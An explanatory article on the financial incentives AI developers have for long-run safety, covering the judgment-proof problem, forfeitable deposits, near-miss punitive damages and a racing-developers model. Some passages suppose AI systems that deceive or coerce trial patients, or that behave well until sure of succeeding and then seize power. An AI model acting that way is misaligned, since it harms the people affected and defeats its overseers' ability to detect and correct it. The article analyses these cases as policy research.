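# Financial stakes held by AI developers and deployers in long-run safety outcomes

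## Why the costs of an AI failure fall mostly on others

A long-run stake in AI safety is a financial interest whose value to its holder depends on how safe an AI system proves to be in the years after its release. The holder might be a developer (a company that trains AI models), a deployer (an organisation that uses a model in its own products or operations), someone who works for either, or the public. Proposals for creating such stakes include deposits that a company forfeits after an accident, insurance, deferred pay, charitable endowments and public shareholding. They are meant to address an old problem in economics, which is that a company can collect most of the profit from a dangerous activity while other people bear most of the damage.

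Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Suppose a developer sells access to a model, and one customer uses it to shut down a power grid. The households without electricity had no part in the sale, and neither the model's price nor the developer's accounts include their losses unless some rule requires it. That rule is usually liability law, under which a court orders whoever caused the harm to pay for it. In principle this removes the externality, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will keep spending on safety as long as an extra dollar of precaution prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

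The "risk factors" in a company's share filing are by definition things that could hurt the shareholders' investment. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it gave them 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They included rogue AI and deadly weapons. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had written little about the risks to everyone else.

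### The judgment-proof problem

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Under limited liability, victims can take the company's assets but, with rare exceptions, not its shareholders' personal property. A company that owes more than it has is called "judgment-proof". The legal economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He pointed out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

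If a company worth 100 (in any unit) has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000, the expected harm is 10, and society should be willing to pay up to 10 to remove the risk. The owners can lose only the company's value, so their expected loss is 1 and they will pay at most 1. They therefore won't buy a safeguard that costs 5, although it would save twice its cost. The victims bear the other 9 of expected loss but have no say in the purchase.

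The ceiling also distorts the decision to go ahead. If the deployment brings in a profit of 4, the owners compare 4 with 1 and proceed, whereas society would compare 4 with 10 and stop. Shavell's example was an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it should not have built, and may then spend too little on safety.

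Shavell proved that under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any harm it causes, a party with few enough assets takes no care, and that its care increases with its assets. A negligence rule, under which the injurer pays only if it fell short of a required standard, does better in his model because meeting the standard removes the liability entirely instead of making a payout less likely. This ranking depends on treating care as effort rather than expense, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses his result for care that costs money. AI safety work mostly does cost money, in salaries and computing time, so his case for negligence probably does not carry over unchanged.

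The company has little reason to buy insurance. In the example, a fair premium for full cover is 10, and 9 of that would pay for losses the owners would never have borne. Shavell showed that owners who care only about average returns will buy no cover, and that more cautious owners will buy it only if they have enough assets to protect.

Requiring companies to buy insurance can create moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads a company to take the efficient level of care if the insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, the company takes no care at all, because its premium is the same however careful it is.

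Friedman (2025) observes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages one owes, is a form of moral hazard, with the public as the unwilling insurer. He proposes making the other leading developers pay what the responsible one cannot. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) adds the problem of "charity hazard", in which a company that expects the government to rescue it has even less to lose. Trout works for an AI insurer and has an interest in the subject, but the point does not depend on that interest.

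Companies have reasons other than lawsuits to be careful, since customers leave a product that hurts them. Trout accepts this, and finds much less for insurers to correct where the accidents are small or the victim is the buyer. The pressure from customers is weakest for rare catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product, and competition between developers weakens it further.

### Why a share resembles an option

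A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The holder's possible gain is unlimited, but they can lose only what they paid for the option. A share in a company that may owe damages has the same kind of payoff. If the company's assets are worth V and it owes D in debts and damages, the shareholders together hold a claim worth the larger of V − D and zero.

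This affects the kind of risk that owners prefer, as well as the amount. Suppose the company worth 100 must choose between two systems. One has a 20% chance of causing harm of 50, and the other has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10 in both cases. But the company can pay the 50 in full and only 100 of the 1,000, so the owners' expected loss is 10 for the first system and 1 for the second. They will therefore choose the second system, which is less likely to cause harm but would cause far more. Their expected loss would still be 1 if the possible harm were 10,000.

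A developer that is running out of money has the most reason to take the risk, because its owners have even less to lose. If the company's value falls from 100 to 10, their expected loss from the 1% risk falls from 1 to 0.1, while a successful release would still make them rich.

### Leaving before the harm appears

These calculations assume that the company's current owners will still own it when the harm occurs, but some AI harms could take years to surface. Anthropic told investors that when models help build their successors, a flaw could pass from one generation to the next and be hard to detect or repair, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

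People can sell their shares long before a slow harm appears. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about $280 million of stock in the November 2026 offering. They cannot sell most of the rest for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so they remain heavily exposed for now. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they need a trading plan fixed in advance. Such restrictions are meant to steady the share price and prevent insider trading, and were not designed to last until a slow harm appears.

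In theory, a seller still bears the shareholders' loss, because a buyer who foresees the harm will pay less. In the example, informed buyers would offer 99 for the company instead of 100, so the sellers would lose 1. This requires buyers to know about a risk that the developer itself may not have found. Even when they do know, the price reflects only the shareholders' loss, not the victims' loss of 9.

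Officials can also escape the consequences of an AI failure, because a minister who welcomes a new system gets the credit at once and may be long out of office when it fails.

### How large the companies and the harms are

The companies that train the most capable AI models are now among the most valuable in the world. Anthropic's market value was about $1.63 trillion on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. A funding round in November valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed in June at $1.75 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*, though much of that value comes from its rocket and satellite businesses.

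Friedman compares the possible harms to two past disasters. By one estimate, the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage. The pandemic figure is roughly ten times Anthropic's market value, the same ratio as in the example. A 1% chance of causing a disaster on that scale would be an expected loss of $160 billion, of which Anthropic's shareholders would bear about $16 billion.

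Katrina is a different matter. Its cost is less than 8% of Anthropic's market value, and Friedman's claim that no AI firm could cover damages of this magnitude looks less certain for a harm of that size than it did when he wrote in 2025. Still, market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect:

- It is not cash. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from its offering and a private share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Even that record sum is less than the cost of Katrina, and the company has plans for the money.
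- It is unstable. CNA's figures have the share price at $73.85 on 25 November and $122.18 eight days later.
- It would probably collapse just when victims needed it, since it is an estimate of future profits from the technology that had just failed. Lenders with security over the company's assets would normally come ahead of the victims too.

Insurance would not currently cover the shortfall. According to CBS News, Anthropic conceded in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, has the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

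A trillion-dollar developer can probably pay for ordinary lawsuits and a fairly large disaster, but it is judgment-proof against the worst cases, meaning it could not pay the damages. A small deployer becomes judgment-proof at a much lower level of damages. An extinction-level event would leave nobody to sue. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing such an event.

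### What each party gains and loses today

| Party | If a deployment goes well | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Profit, a higher valuation, cheaper capital | Damages up to the value of its assets, lost customers, stricter regulation |
| Deployer | Lower costs or a better product | Lawsuits and disruption to its own business, often with few assets to pay from |
| Investor | A share of the profits, without limit | At most the price paid for the shares, and nothing after selling them |
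| Employee | Salary and rising share awards | The job and any unsold shares, but not past pay or the proceeds of past sales |
| Foundation holding AI shares | A larger endowment for its charitable work | A smaller endowment, perhaps when its beneficiaries most need help |
| State | Tax revenue, growth, strategic advantage | Disaster relief, lost revenue, possibly the cost of a rescue |
| Citizen | Better or cheaper services, perhaps a larger pension | Health, property or livelihood, less any compensation that arrives |

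Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, a widely tracked share index, on 21 December 2026, and index funds will then hold its shares on behalf of savers who may never have thought about AI. Each of these savers has a tiny share of the gains but would bear any injury in full. Developers are also exposed to their rivals' failures. Ortutay reported that Anthropic had warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic's own business. A careless developer therefore imposes an externality on its competitors as well as on everyone else.

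### Liability, insurance, collateral and ownership

Four easily confused financial arrangements can shift some of these losses. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Insurance is a contract under which an insurer makes that payment in return for a premium. Collateral is property that a company sets aside beforehand and loses if the harm occurs. Ownership is a claim on the company's remaining value after it has paid what it owes.

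Shavell examined several remedies for the judgment-proof problem and found a defect in each. Compulsory insurance leads companies to make the right choice about whether to take up a risky activity, because the premium reflects the harm they can be expected to cause, but it can make them less careful where insurers cannot observe care. A minimum asset requirement shuts out companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. His example is a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 that must show $2 million in assets before it may open. Extending liability to a parent company or to shareholders works to the extent that they have their own money at risk and can control the company. Direct safety regulation can force a company to take precautions, but a company that complies pays nothing for the remaining risk and so may engage in too much of the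 activity. A later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), again found that both requirements can improve behaviour but can also exclude parties who ought to be allowed to operate.

His list of remedies includes ownership only as something for victims to seize. Shares give their holders a reason to care what happens to a company, but most of that has nothing to do with safety. For example, Anthropic's stock fell 36% from its first-day high in under a week, and Gulf News attributed the start of the slide to fears that insiders would sell.

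## What makes a financial stake a stake in long-run safety

Anthropic's share price could fall that far without any change in the safety of its models. A financial interest must meet five conditions before it gives its holder a lasting reason to care about safety:

1. The holder can lose something they would otherwise have kept.
2. The loss depends on safety and not only on revenue, so that harm to outsiders reduces the value of the holding even if customers and investors don't mind it.
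3. The stake lasts as long as the harm may take to appear.
4. The holder cannot sell it or hedge it away. Hedging means making a second trade that cancels the risk of the first, such as buying the right to sell one's shares at today's price.
5. The money changes hands in a state of the world where money still matters.

The table applies these conditions to four common holdings and to a forfeitable deposit, which is money a company gives to an independent custodian before releasing a system and loses if a stated event occurs.

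| Holding | Can the holder lose? | Does the loss depend on safety? | Does it last? | Is there a way out? | Does money still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's shares | Yes, often most of their wealth | Only through profit | While the founder keeps them | Yes, once any ban on selling ends | Not after extinction |
| Four-year share grant | Yes, the part not yet earned | Only through profit | No | Yes, as each instalment arrives | Not after extinction |
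| Index fund | Yes | Slightly | Possibly for decades | Yes, on any trading day | Not after extinction |
| Pledge of shares to charity | A little, since most of the loss is the charity's | Only through profit | Depends on the promise | Often, if nobody can enforce it | Not after extinction |
| Forfeitable deposit | Yes | Yes, if the contract is about safety | Yes, if the term is long enough | Possibly, by insuring against forfeiture | Yes, if the trigger comes before the disaster |

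Founders have a lot to lose, but share prices follow expected profit, and AI could be very profitable while making most people worse off. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes a quarter less. In the model, AI companies' dividends more than triple, so ordinary investors pay extra for AI shares as partial insurance against losing their livelihoods. A founder whose wealth triples while most households get poorer has a large stake in AI but no financial reason to prevent that particular harm.

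Under four-year vesting, an employee receives a grant of shares in instalments and forfeits the remainder by leaving. This can work against safety, because an engineer who resigns in protest at a careless release loses shares they would have received by staying to finish it. If a model released in year two causes harm in year seven, the engineer could have sold all their vested shares by the end of year four, whether they resigned or stayed.

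The index-fund saver is harder to classify. A failure that shuts down a power grid would hurt many of the companies in the fund, so the saver is exposed to harms that a founder could ignore. But a saver with a few thousand dollars in the fund has no say over what any developer releases, so this stake does not change how developers behave.

A pledge reduces a founder's financial exposure without reducing their influence. A founder who promises 80 of their 100 shares to charity, but keeps the votes until the handover, personally bears a fifth of any fall in the shares' value. Some founders may care enough about the charity to mind the rest of the loss. Only the deposit can meet all five conditions, and only if it is drafted well.

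### What waiting does to a penalty

A payment of F due in t years is worth F ÷ (1 + r)^t today, where r is the yearly return the holder could earn elsewhere. At 10% a year, $100 million due in 20 years is worth about $15 million today. If a safeguard would cut the chance of losing that money from 10% to 5%, a company will pay at most $750,000 for it, compared with $5 million if the loss were immediate.

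At a discount rate of 3%, the same penalty is worth $55 million today, but at 16% it is worth only $5 million. The prospect of advanced AI could push rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that the households that are richest when AI automates human work will control most of that AI. In the model, this raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%.

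A deposit that earns no interest also gives the company less reason to be careful than its size suggests. The company hands over $100 million now and, even if nothing goes wrong, gets back a sum worth only $15 million today. The $85 million difference is in effect an entry fee, which the company loses however safe its system is, so only the remaining $15 million gives it a reason to be careful.

Interest can solve this problem. If the deposit also earns 10%, it grows to $673 million over the 20 years, which is worth $100 million today. A company that causes no harm then loses nothing by posting the deposit, and the full $100 million depends on safety. This works only if the custodian keeps the interest in the account. If the company withdraws it every year, the sum at risk in year 20 is still $100 million, which is worth $15 million today.

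The deposit must also earn as much as the company could have earned by investing the money itself, which is unlikely because a custodian will want safe assets. At 4% the deposit grows to $219 million, which is worth $33 million today to a company that discounts at 10%. The other $67 million is again an entry fee. Riskier assets would narrow the gap, but they might lose their value when victims needed the money. No interest rate would give a personal stake to a chief executive who expects to leave in five years, because the deposit belongs to the company.

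### The extinction objection

The fifth condition causes the most trouble because some of the people who want these stakes are mainly worried about human extinction. The objection assumes that a financial penalty deters people only by threatening to make them worse off. After extinction, there would be no court to collect the money, no victim to receive it and no developer to lose it, so a penalty due only in that event could not make anyone worse off, however large it was.

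A developer would still have a reason to avoid extinction, because whoever destroys the world dies too. The law professor Gabriel Weil made this point in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), but added that they won't feel their own death as heavily as the deaths of eight billion people. The objection is that no contract can add to this motive.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that investors should put no value on anything an asset pays after "doom" or after "bliss", meaning growth so fast that nobody lacks for anything. A reward that a developer would collect only after bliss is therefore as weak an incentive as a fine it would pay only once no people are left.

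Deferred pay is a small exception to this argument, because it gives an executive slightly more to lose from extinction. An executive who receives $10 million today can spend it before any catastrophe, while one who must wait 20 years loses it if humanity goes extinct first. This added loss is trivial compared with the loss of their own life, though, and a fine due at extinction would not give them anything more to lose.

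The objection seems correct, but it applies only to payments that depend on extinction itself. A developer can still lose money earlier for something that made extinction more likely.

### Penalising the release

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accepts the objection and proposes an earlier trigger for the penalty. A developer would post capital before release and forfeit it for releasing a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed.

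The proposal comes from a model of two developers racing for a prize that only the winner gets. Suppose a system costs 10 to release and has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 100. A developer with no rival would wait until the prize reached 22.2, when a 90% chance of winning it would cover the release cost of 10 and the expected catastrophe loss of 10. In a race, the developer faces the same expected loss if its rival releases first, so that loss doesn't affect its decision, and it releases once the prize reaches 11.1. For society, the expected loss includes both developers' losses, so release is worthwhile only once the prize reaches 33.3.

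Tan calls the range between 11.1 and 22.2 the "suicide region", where developers release systems even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the point at which releasing makes sense but not the point at which developers release. A penalty that falls only on the developer that releases does raise the second point. In Tan's formula, the penalty must be twice the catastrophe's cost to each developer, or 200 here, to make developers wait until 33.3. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and considers deposits more useful against disasters that people would survive.

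The formula does not quite match the proposal. It multiplies the deposit by the 10% chance that the system is unsafe, as though the developer forfeited the money only if the system proved unsafe. If every unsafe outcome were extinction, that penalty would be worthless and the developer would still release at 11.1. But if the developer forfeits the deposit for lacking a certificate, the loss is certain, and a deposit of 20 has the same effect as one of 200 under the formula, which makes the proposal far more affordable. The proposal then depends entirely on the certificate, because a developer whose dangerous system passes the test keeps its deposit. Even then, Tan notes, a developer that expects to dominate the world may consider the deposit a fair price.

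### Weil's damages for near misses

Certifying a system as safe requires knowing in advance what a safe system looks like. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes acting after a smaller accident. A court could then make the developer pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked, on top of the victim's compensation.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky to learn in this way that its system would deceive people, since it could not have been sure beforehand that nothing worse would happen. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives each victim's share, S, as:

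S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the harm, as expected when the developer released the system, for which no victim could ever collect. CP is this victim's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm for which victims could collect. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all the injuries.

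In the interview Weil imagined a system with one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, put the value of a life at about $10 million, the figure US regulators use. Weil agreed that this was the right order of magnitude, though courts tend to award somewhat less. At that value, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $1 billion. Eight billion deaths cost $80 quadrillion, and a one in a million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. N is the sum of the two, $81 billion, not counting future generations.

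Suppose that 300 patients each suffer harm worth $1 million. If their injuries are equally related to the larger risk, each receives $1 million in compensation and $270 million in punitive damages. If instead the system's deception injured half of them, with an EP of 1, and ordinary dosing errors injured the others, with an EP of 0.2, the average EP is 0.6. The developer still pays $81 billion in punitive damages, but the deceived patients receive $450 million each and the others $90 million.

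The size of the award depends heavily on the word "expected" in the definition of CT. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong like this, an $81 billion award amounts to an expected cost of $8.1 billion, a tenth of the risk the developer imposed. To make up the difference, the court must charge $810 billion when the accident happens. Weil's definition implies $810 billion, but Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which gives $81 billion. The larger award would be about half of Anthropic's market value, and most developers could not pay either. Insurance policies, as Weil understood it in 2024, stop at about $10 billion. So the size of the award can bring back the judgment-proof problem that the scheme was supposed to solve.

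American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they have no precedent for basing those damages on harm that never occurred. The Constitution also limits how large punitive damages can be relative to compensation, and in this example the ratio is 270 to 1. Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than persuading judges, who have ignored similar advice from Shavell and his co-author Mitchell Polinsky.

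Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether a model could follow particular routes to catastrophe and how likely it would be to take them. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil adds that any policy on AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on some such estimate. That is fair, although most policies do not use the estimate directly to calculate how much someone must pay.

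### Whether small and large failures share causes

Tan states that the same underlying misalignment, a mismatch between a system's goals and its makers' intentions, produces both survivable disasters and extinction. Tan offers no evidence for this, and Weil's scheme depends on something like it being true.

The formula compares each injury's EP with the average, so it can divide a bill among victims but cannot reduce the bill when all the injuries have little to do with the larger risk. If every EP were 0.01, the developer would still owe the full $81 billion. It can avoid paying only by preventing every injury for which someone could sue. If small and large failures share causes, it would be hard to do that without removing most of the catastrophic risk too. But if their causes differ, the developer can fix the small failures and reduce its expected bill from $81 billion to nothing while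 leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that companies might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe.

Weil designed the clinical trial example so that the small failure shares a cause with larger ones, since a system that deceives patients to complete a study might do worse things for a larger goal. Many real incidents are less informative. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst AI incidents as growing from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Inventing a refund policy is a factual error, and correcting it probably does little to stop a later model from seizing power. The paper also reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One defect could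 therefore cause losses in many places at once, but that doesn't connect those small failures to extinction.

The hardest case is a system capable enough to behave well until it can be sure of succeeding, because it would produce no near misses. Filan raised this worry in the interview, and Weil answered that some systems would try and fail, or would pursue narrow goals without caring whether anyone caught them. Weil also said that companies need only expect such cases, even if none occur. But a company that expects its system either to work or to succeed in killing everyone will not expect to be in court. Near-miss damages look most promising for systems that are too weak or too short-sighted to hide their faults, which are also the less worrying ones.

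*Litigating Catastrophe* gives a related test for lawsuits in general. It argues that lawsuits reduce catastrophic risk if no regulation covers the risk, the defendant is creating it, and the suit addresses its underlying cause. Under the opposite conditions, lawsuits may make matters worse, for instance by targeting the people trying to reduce the risk.

### Whether fear of extinction weakens the motive to prevent it

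Even a well-chosen trigger motivates only people who care about the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who come to believe in extinction risk will care less about the future and so invest less in preventing extinction.

In this model, everyone faces a yearly chance m of dying individually and a yearly chance M of dying along with the rest of humanity. A selfish person values next year's welfare at (1 − m)(1 − M) times this year's. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can ignore m if the population is constant, because births replace those who die, but must still multiply by 1 − M because no one is born after extinction. A higher M therefore makes future benefits worth less today to both people.

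A 1% yearly risk of extinction reduces the value of a payment due in 20 years by 18%, and a 5% risk reduces it by 64%, before ordinary discounting. The developers most convinced that AI may soon kill everyone therefore have the least reason to care about losing a deposit 20 years from now.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of why people neglect safety work. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe that a measure will actually lower the risk, which is a large exception because lowering the risk is the purpose of safety work. With constant population and welfare, the future in their model is worth 1 ÷ M years of present welfare, or 100 years if M is 1%. Removing one year's risk entirely is worth M times that, which is always one year of welfare. Recognising a higher risk doesn't change this figure, but someone who denies the risk would give up nothing to remove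 it.

The paradox does hold for a measure that lowers the annual risk by a fixed amount. Cutting M from 1% to 0.9% adds about 11 years of welfare, but cutting it from 10% to 9.9% adds only a tenth of a year. Growiec and Prettner's earlier calculations also suggest a strong motive for prevention. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for all of society would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that seemed almost negligible, especially if the planner was patient.

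### What interest rates reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if investors expected extinction, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be higher, because people who expect to die save less and borrowers must offer higher rates to attract their money. Expecting rapid growth would have the same effect, because people who expect to be much richer also save less. In an earlier essay, they observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

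*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) instead examines how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when developers released new models. Long-term US government yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. This response to news of faster progress would be surprising if investors feared that AI would kill them.

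Yields might also fall because AI shifts wealth to rich households that save more of it, or because it improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also casts doubt on the idea that falling yields mean investors expect less growth. The pattern depends on whether one counts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a point around the median release of such a model. With those releases included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Yields can also rise for reasons unrelated to doom, and a Reuters columnist linked one increase to the enormous sums that companies are borrowing and spending on AI.

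A contract that seizes a developer's deposit when extinction risk rises cannot rely on market prices to detect the rise, because a higher chance of extinction has the same effect on bond prices as a higher chance of an extremely good future. Comparing bonds with other assets does not help, because either change lowers the value of all payments due on a given date by the same proportion. Such a contract might take a developer's money because investors had become more hopeful.

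## Money posted before deployment: escrow and bonds

A deposit contract must define a trigger, the event that makes the developer lose its money, and people must be able to observe that event more directly than a change in bond yields. Tan suggests using the release of a system without a safety certificate. The contract must also specify how much the developer posts, who holds the money and when the developer gets it back. American coal companies have faced the same questions since 1977, when a federal law required them to guarantee in advance that they would restore the land they mined.

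### How a deposit for a model release would work

Suppose a regulator wants $10 billion from a developer before it releases a new model. That is a little under a tenth of what Anthropic raised from its share offering and private sale. The arrangement would have four steps:

1. The regulator sets the sum. For a coal mine, it estimates what it would have to spend to finish restoring the site if the company walked away, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. For a model, it would have to estimate the damage the model might do, which is much harder.
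2. The developer pays the money into escrow, which means that an independent custodian holds it until a stated condition is met. The custodian invests it in something safe. *Bonding out* (2012), which describes a similar proposal for large industrial projects, suggests long-term US Treasury securities.
3. If a trigger occurs, the custodian pays the money to victims or to a public fund. The trigger could be a release without a certificate, or a court's finding that the model caused more than a stated amount of damage.
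4. If no trigger occurs by an agreed date, the custodian returns the money with interest.

Choosing when to return the deposit is harder for AI than for coal. A coal company must show that new plants have grown successfully on the site for five years, or ten in dry areas, and an inspector can check them. A model that has done no harm for five years might still cause harm later, and if the developer has published its weights, other people can run copies indefinitely. Tan would return the deposit once it is clear that the deployment was safe, but proposes no date.

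A surety bond lets the developer keep most of its cash. A third party, called a surety, guarantees the $10 billion in return for a yearly fee and pays if the trigger occurs. Unlike an insurer, the surety can then demand the money back from the developer, so the developer still bears the loss unless it is bankrupt. The surety therefore has a reason to check how careful and solvent the developer is. If it has doubts, it can raise the fee, ask for collateral or refuse to issue the bond.

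### Two developers racing for one prize

Tan first circulated the model of two racing developers in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It uses six quantities:

- V is the value of the prize if the system works.
- I is the investment needed to release it.
- p is the chance that the system is safe.
- D is the loss to each party if it causes a catastrophe.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser of the race.
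- B is the deposit.

Without a deposit, a developer that releases first can expect

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

and a developer whose rival releases first can expect

SpV − (1 − p)D

Each developer releases as soon as going first is worth as much as going second. The catastrophe term, (1 − p)D, is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when they are set equal. What remains is

V = I ÷ ((1 − 2S)p)

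D is not in this formula, so a worse catastrophe does not make anybody wait longer.

Let I be 10, D be 100 and S be 0, as in the earlier example, but let p be 0.8 instead of 0.9. The developers then release once the prize reaches 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5. At that prize, the developer that releases first expects to win 10, spend 10 on the release and lose 20 to catastrophe, so it and its rival each expect a net loss of 20. If the prize is 30, the first developer expects to lose 6 and its rival still expects to lose 20, so a developer will release a system even though it expects to lose money on it.

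With these numbers, a developer with no rival would wait for a prize of 37.5, and society would want it to wait for 62.5.

Only the developer that releases can lose a deposit, so B does not cancel. Tan subtracts (1 − p)B from the payoff of going first, and the threshold becomes

V = (I + (1 − p)B) ÷ ((1 − 2S)p)

To raise the threshold to 62.5 when S is 0, the deposit B must be twice D, or 200. A smaller deposit of 50 still raises the threshold from 12.5 to 25, and Tan concludes that a regulator should ask for as large a deposit as developers can afford.

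Sharing the prize would also work. If the loser gets 40% of it, the threshold is 10 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 62.5, even without a deposit. With equal shares, neither developer would have a reason to go first. Tan would arrange the sharing through a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share very large profits.

The rule that the deposit (B) should be twice the harm to each player (D) holds only because the model has two victims. In general, B must equal the total harm to everyone. Tan's players are countries, so D could include what their citizens lose. If the players are two companies that would lose 100 each while the public loses another 1,000, the deposit has to be 1,200.

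### Whether the deposit depends on harm or on a certificate

A deposit that is certain to be forfeited upon release without a certificate can be much smaller than the deposit in Tan's equation, which is forfeited after a failure. With S at 0, the threshold becomes (I + B) ÷ p, so the deposit B needs to be only 2(1 − p)D, or 40 instead of 200.

The cheaper version, in which the forfeit depends on the certificate, gives a narrower incentive, because a safety improvement is worth money to the developer only if it turns a failing test result into a pass. When the forfeit depends on failure of the system itself, every improvement in safety reduces the expected forfeit. For example, a developer with 200 at stake that raises p from 0.80 to 0.81 reduces its expected forfeit by 2.

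A developer that passes gets its deposit back and returns to the original race. This hardly matters if the certificate is reliable. If certified systems have a 98% chance of being safe, developers will release them once the prize reaches 10.2, while society would prefer that they wait until it reaches 14.3. That gap is much smaller than the one between 12.5 and 62.5.

### Whether the rival always releases

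The catastrophe cancels because Tan assumes that a developer which holds back will see its rival release an equally dangerous system. Suppose the rival does so only with probability q, and that otherwise nothing happens. Waiting then carries an expected loss of q(1 − p)D, and with S at 0 and no deposit the threshold is

V = (I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D) ÷ p

This gives 12.5 if the rival is certain to release, 25 if the chance of release is one half, and 37.5 if the rival will not release. The more a developer doubts that its rival will release, the more the catastrophe deters it.

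Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which each side chooses whether to race. Mutual restraint can be stable there if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan answers that the race has already started and that each participant now assumes the others will accelerate. That may be true, but they would gain a lot by slowing down together. Tan assumes that p rises with the time spent on safety research, t, as p = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. Developers that have reached 80% would need 43% more research time to reach 90%, which would lower the prize at which society should want a release from 62.5 to 33.3.

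No existing regulator could take deposits from both the United States and China, the two racers Tan has in mind. If only one of them posts 200, it won't release for a prize below 62.5. A rival that knows this can wait until 37.5. The release would therefore come later than in the original race, but the side that posted the deposit would lose, which gives each side a good reason not to post one alone.

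Some developers believe that they are safer than their rivals, and Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose a developer puts its own p at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. Letting the rival go first would then add 10 to the developer's expected loss from catastrophe. That equals the whole cost of releasing, so the developer will release for any prize. For this developer, the prospect of a worse catastrophe is a reason to go faster. The deposit that makes it wait for 62.5 rises from 200 to 250, and each developer may believe it is the safer one.

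Assuming that the loser gets nothing may overstate the necessary deposit. If second place is worth a fifth of the prize, the deposit falls from 200 to 100, or to 20 if forfeiture is certain. Investors currently value both Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion, so they don't seem to expect one company to take everything. But Tan's claim is about a future system that would give its owner military as well as commercial dominance, and today's share prices are weak evidence about that.

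### Bonded oil drillers in Texas

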